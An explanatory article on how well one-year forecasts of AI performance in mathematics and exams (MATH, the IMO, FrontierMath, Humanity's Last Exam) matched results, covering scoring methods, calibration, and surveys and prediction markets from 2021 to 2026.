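# One-year forecasts of AI in mathematics and examinations: when they were too optimistic, when too cautious, and why

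## What a one-year forecast claims and how it is scored

A one-year forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement about what AI systems will have achieved about twelve months later. Researchers, company heads, professional forecasters and users of prediction websites all make them. Many of these forecasts are about mathematics and written examinations, because outsiders can check results such as a percentage of correct answers, a medal or a proof. A forecaster might say that the best system will score 50% on a hard exam by the end of next December, or that no AI will settle a famous conjecture before then.

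It is easy to find one-year forecasts based on benchmark scores (AI systems' results on a fixed set of questions or tasks) that were too optimistic, and others that were too cautious. A handful of either proves little about the common claim that such forecasts have repeatedly been too optimistic. Testing that claim requires a rule for what counts as optimistic, a record of what forecasters wrote before the outcome, and some care with probabilities.

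Here, a forecast is "optimistic" if the forecaster expected more or faster AI progress than occurred, and "cautious" if the forecaster expected less or slower progress. Neither word implies that progress is good, so someone who dreads a powerful AI system and wrongly predicts it for next year has made an optimistic forecast. A forecast score is optimistic if it is too high, and a forecast date is optimistic if it is too early. For example, a forecast of 60% is optimistic by 15 percentage points if the outcome is 45%, and a forecast of March is optimistic by seven months if the event happens in October. Yes/no questions are less simple and are discussed below.

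### What people forecast

A score on a fixed test is the easiest target to extrapolate, because the questions stay the same, older systems provide earlier scores, and the scale stops at 100%. Results in human competitions are less regular, since the organisers write new problems every year and human markers judge the answers. Open problems are mathematical questions that have no accepted solution when someone poses them to the AI system. Forecasters have no trend to extrapolate for these, because the record contains only failures until a problem is solved.

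An open problem may also have no solution of the kind requested. In *Inverse Galois*, a problem that the research organisation Epoch AI puts to AI systems, the task is to find a polynomial whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23. Mathematicians expect that such a polynomial exists, but nobody has proved it. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance that AI finds the polynomial this year is therefore estimating both whether it exists and whether AI can find it in that time.

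### The tests

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, with 7,500 for training AI models and 5,000 for testing them. Each problem has a difficulty grade from 1 to 5. A program compares the model's final answer with the official one and ignores the reasoning. In one sample problem, Tom has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the solver must count the different groups of two he can choose. The answer is 7, made up of one pair of yellows and six pairs of mixed colours. For comparison with people, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the test problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8. A three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad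 solved 18 and made arithmetic errors on the other two.

The **International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO)** is the yearly world mathematics championship for school students. According to the IMO's *What is IMO?*, contestants face six problems over two days, with four and a half hours for each day's three. Markers award up to 7 points per problem, for a maximum of 42, and full marks require a complete proof. The first problem, from 1959, was far easier than modern ones. Contestants had to prove that the fraction (21n+4)/(14n+3) cannot be simplified for any natural number n. (Three times the denominator minus twice the numerator is 1, so the two have no common factor greater than 1.)

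About half the contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad win medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. Under the contest's *Regulations*, the jury of team leaders decides the prizes after the contest, and the problems that countries propose should be new. So a forecaster who predicts "gold" in January knows neither the problems nor how many points gold will require. The same rules ban computers from the examination room, so an AI system cannot compete as a contestant. A "gold medal" for AI is shorthand for solutions that markers score at or above the human cut-off for gold. A careful forecaster also has to specify who marks the solutions, how long the system may run, and whether people may first translate the problems into a formal language.

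Epoch AI launched the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 with funding from OpenAI, which has access to part of it. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days, with answers that a computer can check and that a guesser should get right less than 1% of the time. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is at research level. Epoch describes the original 50 Tier 4 problems as "short-term research projects by professors and postdocs" (quoted in *AI co-mathematician*, 2026).

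One public sample problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* defines a sequence of integers by a rule with very large coefficients. The task is to find the smallest prime p that leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7 and for which the sequence extends to a continuous function on the p-adic integers (a number system in which two numbers are close when a high power of p divides their difference). The key step in the published solution is to find the primes that divide both 370,639,958 and 198,130,309,621. The only one with the right remainder is 9811, which is the answer. A proof would also have to rule out every smaller prime. A system that submitted 9811 without doing this would still get the point, but an IMO marker would deduct marks for the gap.

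Forecasts about FrontierMath also depend heavily on their resolution criteria, the written rules that settle a forecasting question. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected many of the problems and withdrew twelve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now lists 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4, and twelve of the total are public. A forecast from early 2025 and a score from late 2026 therefore refer to different sets of problems. The test conditions can also differ. Epoch AI's standard set-up stops a system after a million tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write), but the developers of the system in *AI co-mathematician* set no such limit when Epoch AI tested it on Tier 4. A forecasting question about "the best score on Tier 4" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the set-up.

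**Humanity's Last Exam (HLE)**, by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), contains 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, gathered from nearly a thousand experts. It includes only questions that leading models of the time had failed. Roughly a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short exact answer, which a second AI model compares with the official one. Sample questions cover Biblical Hebrew syllables, category theory, and the number of paired tendons supported by a small paired bone near a hummingbird's tail. *ReThinker* (2026) counts 976 mathematics questions among the 2,158 in a text-only version, about 45%, so an HLE forecast is in large part a mathematics forecast.

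**The Erdős problems.** The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) left behind more than a thousand questions. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and tracks which remain open. One open problem is whether 4/n is a sum of three fractions with numerator 1 for every whole number n from 2 upwards. For example, 4/5 is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. The problems vary widely in difficulty and in how much attention they have had, so a forecast that AI will solve "an Erdős problem" is far weaker than a forecast that it will solve a named one.

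In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, which is closely tied to the distribution of the primes. The institute pays only after publication and a waiting period, so "AI solves a Millennium problem by December" and "the institute awards the prize by December" have very different odds.

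### Medians, intervals and calibration

Some forecasts are too vague to score. Phan and colleagues wrote that it was "plausible" that models could exceed 50% on HLE by the end of 2025. They attached no probability, so a reader may take the word to mean 20% or 70%. A reader who chooses to treat the 50% as a prediction can still tell whether it was too optimistic or too cautious.

The publication AI Digest collected numerical forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, and Epoch AI's analysis of the survey reports the median answer to each question. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted. If five people predict scores of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 90, the median is 40, and it would still be 40 if the highest prediction were 55 instead of 90. "Median" can also describe a single person's forecast, where it means the value that she thinks the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall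 short of.

She can also state a credible interval, a range that she believes will contain the outcome with a given probability. An 80% interval from 25 to 60 usually means she sees a 10% chance of a score below 25 and a 10% chance of one above 60. A score of 58 would be well above her median of 40, but it would not greatly surprise her because it is within the interval.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Phan and colleagues apply the idea to AI models, which should be right on half of the questions where they claim 50% confidence. For human forecasters, about eight in ten outcomes should fall inside their 80% intervals, and outcomes should land above and below their medians about equally often. The medians therefore give a direct test for optimism. If a forecaster's medians are sound and ten questions are independent, the chance that nine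 or more of her ten medians turn out too high is 11 in 1,024, about 1%. Nine in ten would be good evidence of an optimistic lean, but six in ten would not.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure for yes/no questions is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
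|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Because the error is squared, a forecaster worsens her expected score if she shades her probability up to sound bold or down to sound sober. If she believes an event has probability q and states p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope of this expression in p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, at p = q.

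If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to an AI system solving some problem within the year, and it does, her score is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, much worse than the 0.25 she would have received for saying 50%. This does not prove her forecast wrong, because a well-calibrated forecaster who makes many 10% forecasts will score 0.81 on about one in ten of them. If three or more of ten unrelated 10% forecasts came true, there would be reason to suspect her calibration, since the chance of that is only about 7% when the probabilities are right.

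A single yes/no forecast should be called "optimistic" only if the forecaster gave more than 50% to an event that did not happen, and "cautious" only if she gave less than 50% to one that did. Simply subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the probability would label every forecast above zero as optimistic when the event did not happen, even a forecast of 1%. It would also label every forecast below 100% as cautious when the event did happen. Even under the 50% rule, the label shows only the direction of the miss and does not measure the forecaster's skill. For a batch of questions, it is better to compare the average probability with the share of events that occurred. If the probabilities average 30% and six of twenty events occur, the forecasts were neither optimistic nor cautious overall.

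### Why a count of misses can mislead

All of these calculations assumed that the questions were unrelated, which is rarely true of forecasts about AI. Epoch AI notes that one model, OpenAI's o3, changed the starting scores for three of the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey. It also finds that scores on those benchmarks are quite correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability.

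Suppose, as an extreme case, that twenty questions will all resolve yes if some company releases a much stronger model before December, and no otherwise. A forecaster rightly puts the chance of a release at 30%, so she answers 30% to every question. If the model is released, her average Brier score is 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 she would have scored by answering 50% every time. She appears to have been far too cautious on twenty separate questions, but all twenty results came from a single event to which she had given a reasonable probability.

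When forecast errors are partly correlated, statisticians calculate an effective number of questions. If n errors all have the same variance and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is as informative as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent errors. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and adding more barely helps, because at that correlation the effective number can never exceed 2. The correlation between AI benchmarks in any given year is unknown, but a run of forecasts that were too high in 2025, or too low in 2026, should count for much less than its length suggests. Having many forecasters does not solve this either, because people who read the same things tend to err together, and AI Digest recruited its 421 forecasters mainly through its own newsletter and its posts on X.

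Remembered predictions have a different defect. People quote a forecast years later because it failed badly or because a famous person made it, and they forget modest forecasts that proved right. Collections of remembered predictions therefore over-represent large errors. The direction of those errors depends on the collector, since sceptics about AI tend to save forecasts that were too optimistic and enthusiasts those that were too cautious. People also simplify the wording of a forecast when they recall it. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) includes a recollection by a mathematician who later wrote problems for Tier 4. It describes a feeling at the launch of FrontierMath that machines would not exceed five per cent and that the benchmark would be safe for years. That may well have been the mood, but the passage dates from about two years after the launch, names no forecaster and gives no probability,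 and the launch announcement by Besiroglu and colleagues contains no forecast of scores. The recollection is therefore weaker evidence than a single response to a survey whose organisers fixed the questions beforehand and kept every answer.

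## Surveys and tournaments: mathematics forecasts checked against results

Since 2021 several organisers have asked groups of people for numerical forecasts of AI progress, kept every answer and compared it with the result. On mathematics the largest errors came from forecasts that were too cautious, and the records do not support the common claim that forecasts of benchmark scores are usually too optimistic. Whether a forecast is labelled too optimistic or too cautious also depends heavily on luck. Two of the best-known results would have come out differently if a company had announced its new model a day or a few weeks later.

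### The 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt set up a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. Contestants had until the end of September to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, which Steinhardt's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, had created. The others were MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, and two tests of image and video recognition. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool.

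Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the first year's forecasts with the results. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the forecasting contest opened, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, which they had not expected until about 2025. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Their combined probability distribution had given scores this high on either test a very low probability. They were also too cautious about video recognition, though by less. They expected more progress than occurred only on a test of recognizing images deliberately altered to cause errors.

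The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved, which Steinhardt heard was a coincidence. The forecast of 12.7% was too cautious by almost 38 percentage points. In a later post, Steinhardt put the record before Minerva at about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast would have been too optimistic by nearly 6 points.

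The forecasters were still partly at fault, because a wider distribution would have allowed for a sudden jump, and such jumps had happened before. One reader of Steinhardt's post pointed to LAMBADA, a language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication.

Part of the error came from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution contestants could enter. Eli Lifland, a contestant who later helped run the surveys described below, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. He thought the limit had made little difference for MATH, because he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile without it.

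Steinhardt also had a separate check on the contestants' skill. He had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. They used different software with no such limit. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher than the one Minerva reached in 2022.

Machine-learning researchers would probably have done even worse. Steinhardt was surprised in 2021 by how high the contestants' forecasts for MATH were, and he considered himself more bullish than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was far too hard for the models. But he had no written forecasts from a sample of researchers, so this is an informed guess.

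### The second year, and the effect of the rules

After this failure, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts on 17 July 2022 for the end of June 2023. He reported the results in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best score on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had been slightly too optimistic. He had been slightly too cautious about MMLU, where the result was at the 66th percentile. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, had very similar distributions and did about as well.

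The Hypermind contestants forecast MATH well this time, with a distribution that was narrower than Steinhardt's but still included the result. On MMLU they missed badly again. Steinhardt had warned in advance that their median of 72.5% looked too low, based on a calculation the contestants could also have made: combining two existing language models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already score 74.2%. OpenAI then released GPT-4, which scored far outside the contestants' distribution.

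The MATH result depended on what the rules allowed. It came from a paper in which GPT-4 was fine-tuned on mathematical solutions. Another method in the paper improved performance by about 10% more, but it used training data that the contest rules excluded. If the rules had allowed it, Steinhardt's forecast would probably have counted as cautious. Weeks after the deadline, another group reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code. That would not have counted either, because the organisers had banned calculators. They wanted to test problem-solving, and a short program can solve some competition problems by trying a thousand cases.

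Steinhardt had also written down his reasons, so he could check whether he had been right by accident. He had listed several possible sources of improvement on MATH and found a total gain of 14 points easy to imagine; the actual gain, by his count, was 18. Most of these sources did contribute, but he had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data, which raises scores further. His success covers only two questions, and he noted that experts who register a forecast may be better than those who do not.

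A participant in the contest wrote under Steinhardt's post that he had stayed out of an MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. A result that looks like a sudden jump to outside forecasters may already be known inside a company, and extrapolating from published scores cannot reveal it.

### Olympiad gold: a three-year forecast

The Minerva result barely changed expectations about harder mathematics. One reader of Steinhardt's 2022 post remarked that the Metaculus forecast for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had hardly moved.

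That same summer, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asked participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament about a gold medal. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, who also tried to change one another's minds. Some were experts in fields such as AI, climate or nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate prediction. The institute's report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

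According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching Olympiad gold as early as it did, and the domain experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that one of their models had solved five of that year's six problems. Both scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the cut-off for a human gold medal. The competition's markers graded Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its own.

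The superforecasters' probability has a Brier score of about 0.95 and the experts' about 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. But the forecast covered about three years, so it is weak evidence of how well people predict one year ahead. The tournament closed before OpenAI released ChatGPT, several generations of systems before the ones that won gold.

Participants were also too cautious about three benchmarks. Domain experts gave the actual results probabilities of 21.4% on MATH, 25% on MMLU and 43.5% on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. Superforecasters gave them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Across these three benchmarks and the Olympiad, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. All four misses stemmed from the same advances in language models, so they were far from independent.

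Steinhardt attributed part of the superforecasters' error on MATH to the timing of Minerva's result. In the tournament's first stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just achieved. They had raised their forecasts sharply by the final stage. The experts may have started higher only because they had heard about Minerva in time.

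Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not gloomy about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated, by a factor of at least thirty, how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

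The institute found that individual participants could not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not occur. Assuming no change would have failed badly on AI benchmarks. Doubting dramatic change helps forecasters on most subjects, but it made their forecasts of AI benchmarks less accurate.

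### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The survey by AI Digest comes closer to a test of one-year forecasts. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and respondents forecast the best results by 31 December 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). All questions were optional, and 353 of the 421 respondents answered the one about FrontierMath.

The respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score at the end of the year was 40.7%. Their forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from real projects (88% against an outcome of 80.9%). It was too low for Cybench, which consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions (62% against 82%), and for OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use (60% against 72.6%). On RE-Bench, which compares AI systems with human engineers on machine-learning research tasks,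 they expected 1.1 and the result was 1.13.

The near-perfect FrontierMath median is less impressive than it looks, because it pools early forecasts whose median was too low with later ones whose median was too high. When the survey opened, the best score on the benchmark was 2%. About three weeks later, OpenAI announced o3 with a score of about 25%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was "around 30%" below the eventual result before this announcement and around 10% too high afterwards. The first figure must refer to percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues note that o3 had already exceeded the earlier median. If the second does too, the median forecast was roughly 11% before the announcement and roughly 50% after it.

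So one group was far too cautious and another somewhat too optimistic, but their combined median was very accurate. Across the whole survey, 138 of the people on the final leaderboard had answered before OpenAI announced o3 and 275 after, according to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress and worked on the survey with AI Digest. If OpenAI had announced o3 a month later, after the survey closed, almost everyone would have started from 2%, and people would now probably cite the survey as a striking case of excessive caution. They might cite it as a case of hype if the announcement had come a month earlier.

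The date of an answer also affected individual rankings. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 8th among the 138 people who answered before o3, but 41st overall. At least 33 people who had seen o3 therefore finished ahead of him, and some of them may have done so only because they had more information.

### Why people over-reacted to o3

The analyst who wrote up the survey for Epoch AI made the same error as the respondents who answered after o3. In May 2025 he had written that he expected the best FrontierMath score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and that he thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level, half at graduate and a quarter at research level, so a system that solved the undergraduate problems and most of the graduate ones would score close to 75%.

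Afterwards he gave two reasons for his mistake. The levels of difficulty do not separate the problems that AI can solve from those it cannot, partly because a system can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without doing the full mathematics. A system may therefore get a research-level problem right and fail on an easier one. He had also read too much into o3. The rise from 2% to about 25% had come within a month of the benchmark's release, and he took it as a sign of how fast scores would continue to climb. In fact it was one unusually large step. (Whether a different scale, such as log-odds, would have given a better extrapolation is a question for the section on extrapolating scores.)

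Traders on Manifold, a website where users bet on future events, made errors in both directions on the same question. The site's first market on it put every score from 30% to 100% in a single band. After o3 that band was too wide to be useful, so the site opened a new market, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* In February 2025, prices in a version with only 14 traders implied a 59% chance of a score of 50% or more. By late October, traders in a larger version gave a 57% chance to a score below 35%. The actual result fell in the 40% to 45% band, which was given a 12% chance in February and 9% in October, so the forecast was no better two months ahead than ten months ahead.

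### Two scores for o3

Some of the optimism after o3 may have come from a mismatch between two measurements. The figure of about 25% came from OpenAI's own test, but the organisers settled the question with Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored at most about 18.7%. Epoch AI's analyst notes that its figures are often somewhat lower than those OpenAI reports.

Such a gap can arise innocently, because a company that tests its own model can choose how much computing time to use on each problem, and more time usually raises the score. The survey limited this by excluding results that cost more than paying a human to do the same work. Binksmith and colleagues therefore listed o3 at 24%, an estimate based on what o3 and human mathematicians would cost, and marked it as unconfirmed. OpenAI also had access to all but 50 of the problems and their solutions. This does not show that OpenAI trained o3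 on them, but it is a good reason to prefer the independent score.

On Epoch AI's measurements, the best score rose 22 points, from 18.7% to 40.7%. A respondent who foresaw exactly that rise but added it to OpenAI's 25% would have answered 47% and looked about six points too optimistic. The mismatch could therefore account for more than half of the apparent over-reaction.

On Cybench a faulty starting point had the opposite effect and made the forecast too low. AI Digest told respondents that the best score was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Respondents expected a rise of 27 points. Added to the correct starting point, that rise would have given a forecast of 72% and halved their error. Some also expected companies not to publish high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

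Respondents knew the starting score on SWE-bench Verified but still forecast too high a result. They argued that developers were working hard to raise the score and that benchmark scores tend to approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI's analyst thought these arguments sound and could not say why the score had stopped near 80%. He found that all the models Epoch had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems. The median respondent expected a single system to solve slightly more than all of them combined.

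### How often the intervals held the result

Respondents could also give 80% credible intervals. The outcome fell within 87.0% of these intervals on SWE-bench Verified, 86.6% on RE-Bench, 85.8% on OSWorld, 76.5% on FrontierMath and 70.0% on Cybench. The average was about 81%, almost exactly the 80% expected and far closer to it than Hypermind's forecasts for 2022 came.

However, the average is based on only five related questions, and each percentage is the share of people whose interval contained the result of one question. Fewer than half of those who answered the FrontierMath question gave a valid interval, and those who did may think more carefully about uncertainty than the rest. On a question about the combined revenue of three AI companies, only 57.7% of the intervals contained the result. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, so even people who expected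 rapid progress could badly underestimate it.

### Forecasts for 2026

The same organisers ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. One question asks respondents to predict the best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4, the research-level problems, by the end of the year. The record at the end of December 2025 was 18.8%. According to Epoch AI's *Impact report 2025*, AI models had between them solved only 17 of the 48 private problems by January.

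Manifold traders bet on that question under the survey's rules in *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31, 2026?* In February their prices implied a median of about 64%, which meant the record would more than triple in a year. They gave a 13% chance to a score of 80% or more and a 4% chance to 90% or more. By May, after a new OpenAI model had solved 38% of the problems, the implied median had risen only to about 68%, and the chance of 80% or more only to 16%.

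In June the probability of a Tier 4 score of at least 80% was 98.9% in another Manifold market, *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* The record has passed 80%, and it cannot fall because the question is about the highest score of the year. Traders had been much too cautious, even in May, with about a month to go. Epoch AI's June corrections to the problems may explain part of the jump, since the survey's rules accept an updated problem set of comparable difficulty.

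Doing well in the survey for 2025 did not guarantee accurate forecasts for 2026. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in that survey, published forecasts in January 2026 and reviewed them in August in *Hurtling through 2026*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. By early March, her forecast for the length of software tasks that AI systems could complete looked too low. She had also predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal during the year. When she heard that AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems, she at first thought this prediction had clearly failed, but on closer inspection she found the case more ambiguous.

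### Who answered

| Who forecast, and when | Question | Horizon | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind contestants, Aug–Sept 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 9–10 months | 12.7% | 50.3% | Cautious |
| Hypermind contestants, Aug–Sept 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 9–10 months | 57.1% | About 68% | Cautious |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | 11 months | Median slightly above the outcome | 69.6% | Slightly optimistic |
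| Superforecasters, June–Oct 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | About 3 years | 2.3% | Yes | Cautious |
| Domain experts, June–Oct 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | About 3 years | 8.6% | Yes | Cautious |
| AI Digest respondents before o3 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | About 1 year | Roughly 11% | 40.7% | Cautious |
| AI Digest respondents after o3 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | About 1 year | Roughly 50% | 40.7% | Optimistic |
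| All AI Digest respondents | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | About 1 year | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| All AI Digest respondents | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | About 1 year | 88% | 80.9% | Optimistic |
| All AI Digest respondents | Cybench, end of 2025 | About 1 year | 62% | 82% | Cautious |
| All AI Digest respondents | OSWorld, end of 2025 | About 1 year | 60% | 72.6% | Cautious |
| All AI Digest respondents | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | About 1 year | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
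| Manifold traders, Feb 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4 at 80% or more in 2026 | 10–11 months | 13% | Yes | Cautious |

None of these groups represents AI researchers as a whole. Hypermind's contestants were professional generalists, and one participant thought the group knew less about AI than forecasters elsewhere. Their failure shows that general forecasting skill was not enough, but it does not show what specialists would have predicted. The tournament is more informative on this point because it put the same questions to specialists and generalists. On all four AI questions, the experts gave what happened a higher probability than the superforecasters did, but still less than 50%.

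AI Digest's respondents were unusual in the other direction. Almost three-quarters claimed some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI's analyst thinks they probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else in the world. Yet only one of their five benchmark medians was clearly too high. If forecasts based on benchmarks were generally too optimistic, that should have been easy to see in this group.

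Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts for FrontierMath than those who expected them later, but the two groups' overall accuracy on the benchmarks was about the same. The small difference in accuracy could easily have arisen by chance.

A more conventional panel was again too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a group of experts, who have also given odds on the Millennium Prize Problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports their median forecast for the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Based on results published soon after the survey closed, the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A newspaper would have printed a cautious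 forecast for the coming year if it had asked this panel about AI, but an optimistic one for FrontierMath if it had asked AI Digest's readers just after o3.

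## Exam scores: the forecasts for Humanity's Last Exam that were too high

The clearest case of over-optimism about an AI benchmark in 2025 is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Its creators thought models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and many forecasters came to expect about that score. On 2 February 2026, the best score on the dashboard of the Center for AI Safety, which co-created the exam, was still 38.3%, according to *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), a question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open. But by then several companies had reported 50% or more for systems that could search the web or run programs, so the size of the error depends heavily on which score is used.

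### A remark in January and a jump in February

When Phan and colleagues released the exam on 24 January 2025, no model they tested reached 10%. OpenAI's o1 scored 9.1%, and GPT-4o scored 3.3%. DeepSeek-R1, which cannot read images, scored 9.4% on the questions without pictures. The scores were low partly by design, because of how the organisers had filtered the questions.

Phan and colleagues thought 50% plausible because models had gone from near zero to near perfect on earlier tests in a short time. They cited ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These examples are weak support for a particular date, because a list of tests that models mastered quickly leaves out the tests on which scores rose slowly, and "a short time" could as easily mean two years as eleven months. They also warned in the same paper that small changes in scores close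 to zero are weak evidence of progress.

Nine days later OpenAI released deep research, an agent that runs on its o3 model and spends 5 to 30 minutes searching for and combining information. It scored 26.6% on the exam, almost three times the previous record. McKenna (2025), in *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam*, quoted a much bolder forecast than the paper's. Frank Downing, a director of research at the investment firm ARK Invest, had written that the exam "could be saturated within the next 12 months".

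An exam is saturated when the best systems score close to the attainable maximum. A year after Downing's note, the highest score on the *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, compiled by the video-conferencing company Zoom, was about 55%, with or without the picture questions. Zoom takes the scores from developers' own reports, so the list presents the results favourably. Even by these scores, Downing's forecast was too optimistic, though it was hedged.

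Dan Hendrycks, who led the creation of the exam, also mentioned 50% in the press, but as a threshold with no date attached. According to McKenna, he said that once models passed that score, humans could safely be said to have met their match on such questions.

The jump in February gave forecasters a poor starting point. Deep research could browse the web, but the official leaderboard focuses on models without such tools. The data company Scale AI, which co-created the exam, runs that leaderboard. On 10 April the top score in its *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) was 18.81%, so anyone who treated 26.6% as the current record when forecasting the leaderboard started almost eight points too high. Respondents to the AI Digest survey had the same problem with o3's score on FrontierMath.

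### What forecasters expected during the year

On 18 March 2025 Metaculus opened a question about the highest score any AI would reach on the full exam before 2026. When 14 people had answered, the median was 64.6% and the lower quartile was 50.6%, so they gave AI about a three-in-four chance of scoring above 50%. After ten more people had joined, Metaculus showed an estimate of 55.4%. With so few forecasters, two or three new arrivals can move the median by several points, so the change may not reflect new information.

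Two Manifold markets on nearly the same question gave different forecasts. On 25 May, the prices in *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?* implied a 55% chance of a score above 50%, an 18% chance of one above 75% and a 6% chance of one above 90%. A day earlier, the prices in *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* had implied only a 37% chance of a score of 50% or more. If the score stayed below 50%, only the first market's traders were too optimistic about that threshold. The second market's implied median, about 44%, was still higher than the 38.3% on the dashboard.

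The difference of 18 points may be partly due to the markets' different rules. In the first market, the organiser could use Scale AI's leaderboard "or other credible sources". In the second, other sources counted only if the leaderboard was out of date at the end of the year. A trader who expected companies to announce higher scores than Scale AI measured therefore had a reason to pay more in the first market. Thin trading could also explain much of the difference.

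By 1 August the traders in Manifold's second market had become more optimistic. They now gave a 57% chance to a score of 50% or higher, and the implied median was about 53%. The likely cause is xAI's announcement of Grok 4 in July, discussed below. One trader, however, found an expected score of 53.6% "quite high" and doubted that simply scaling up models would continue to work. Others argued about whether a system with web search should count. One thought that AI is still AI whatever tools it has, and another asked whether those tools could include live chat with human experts.

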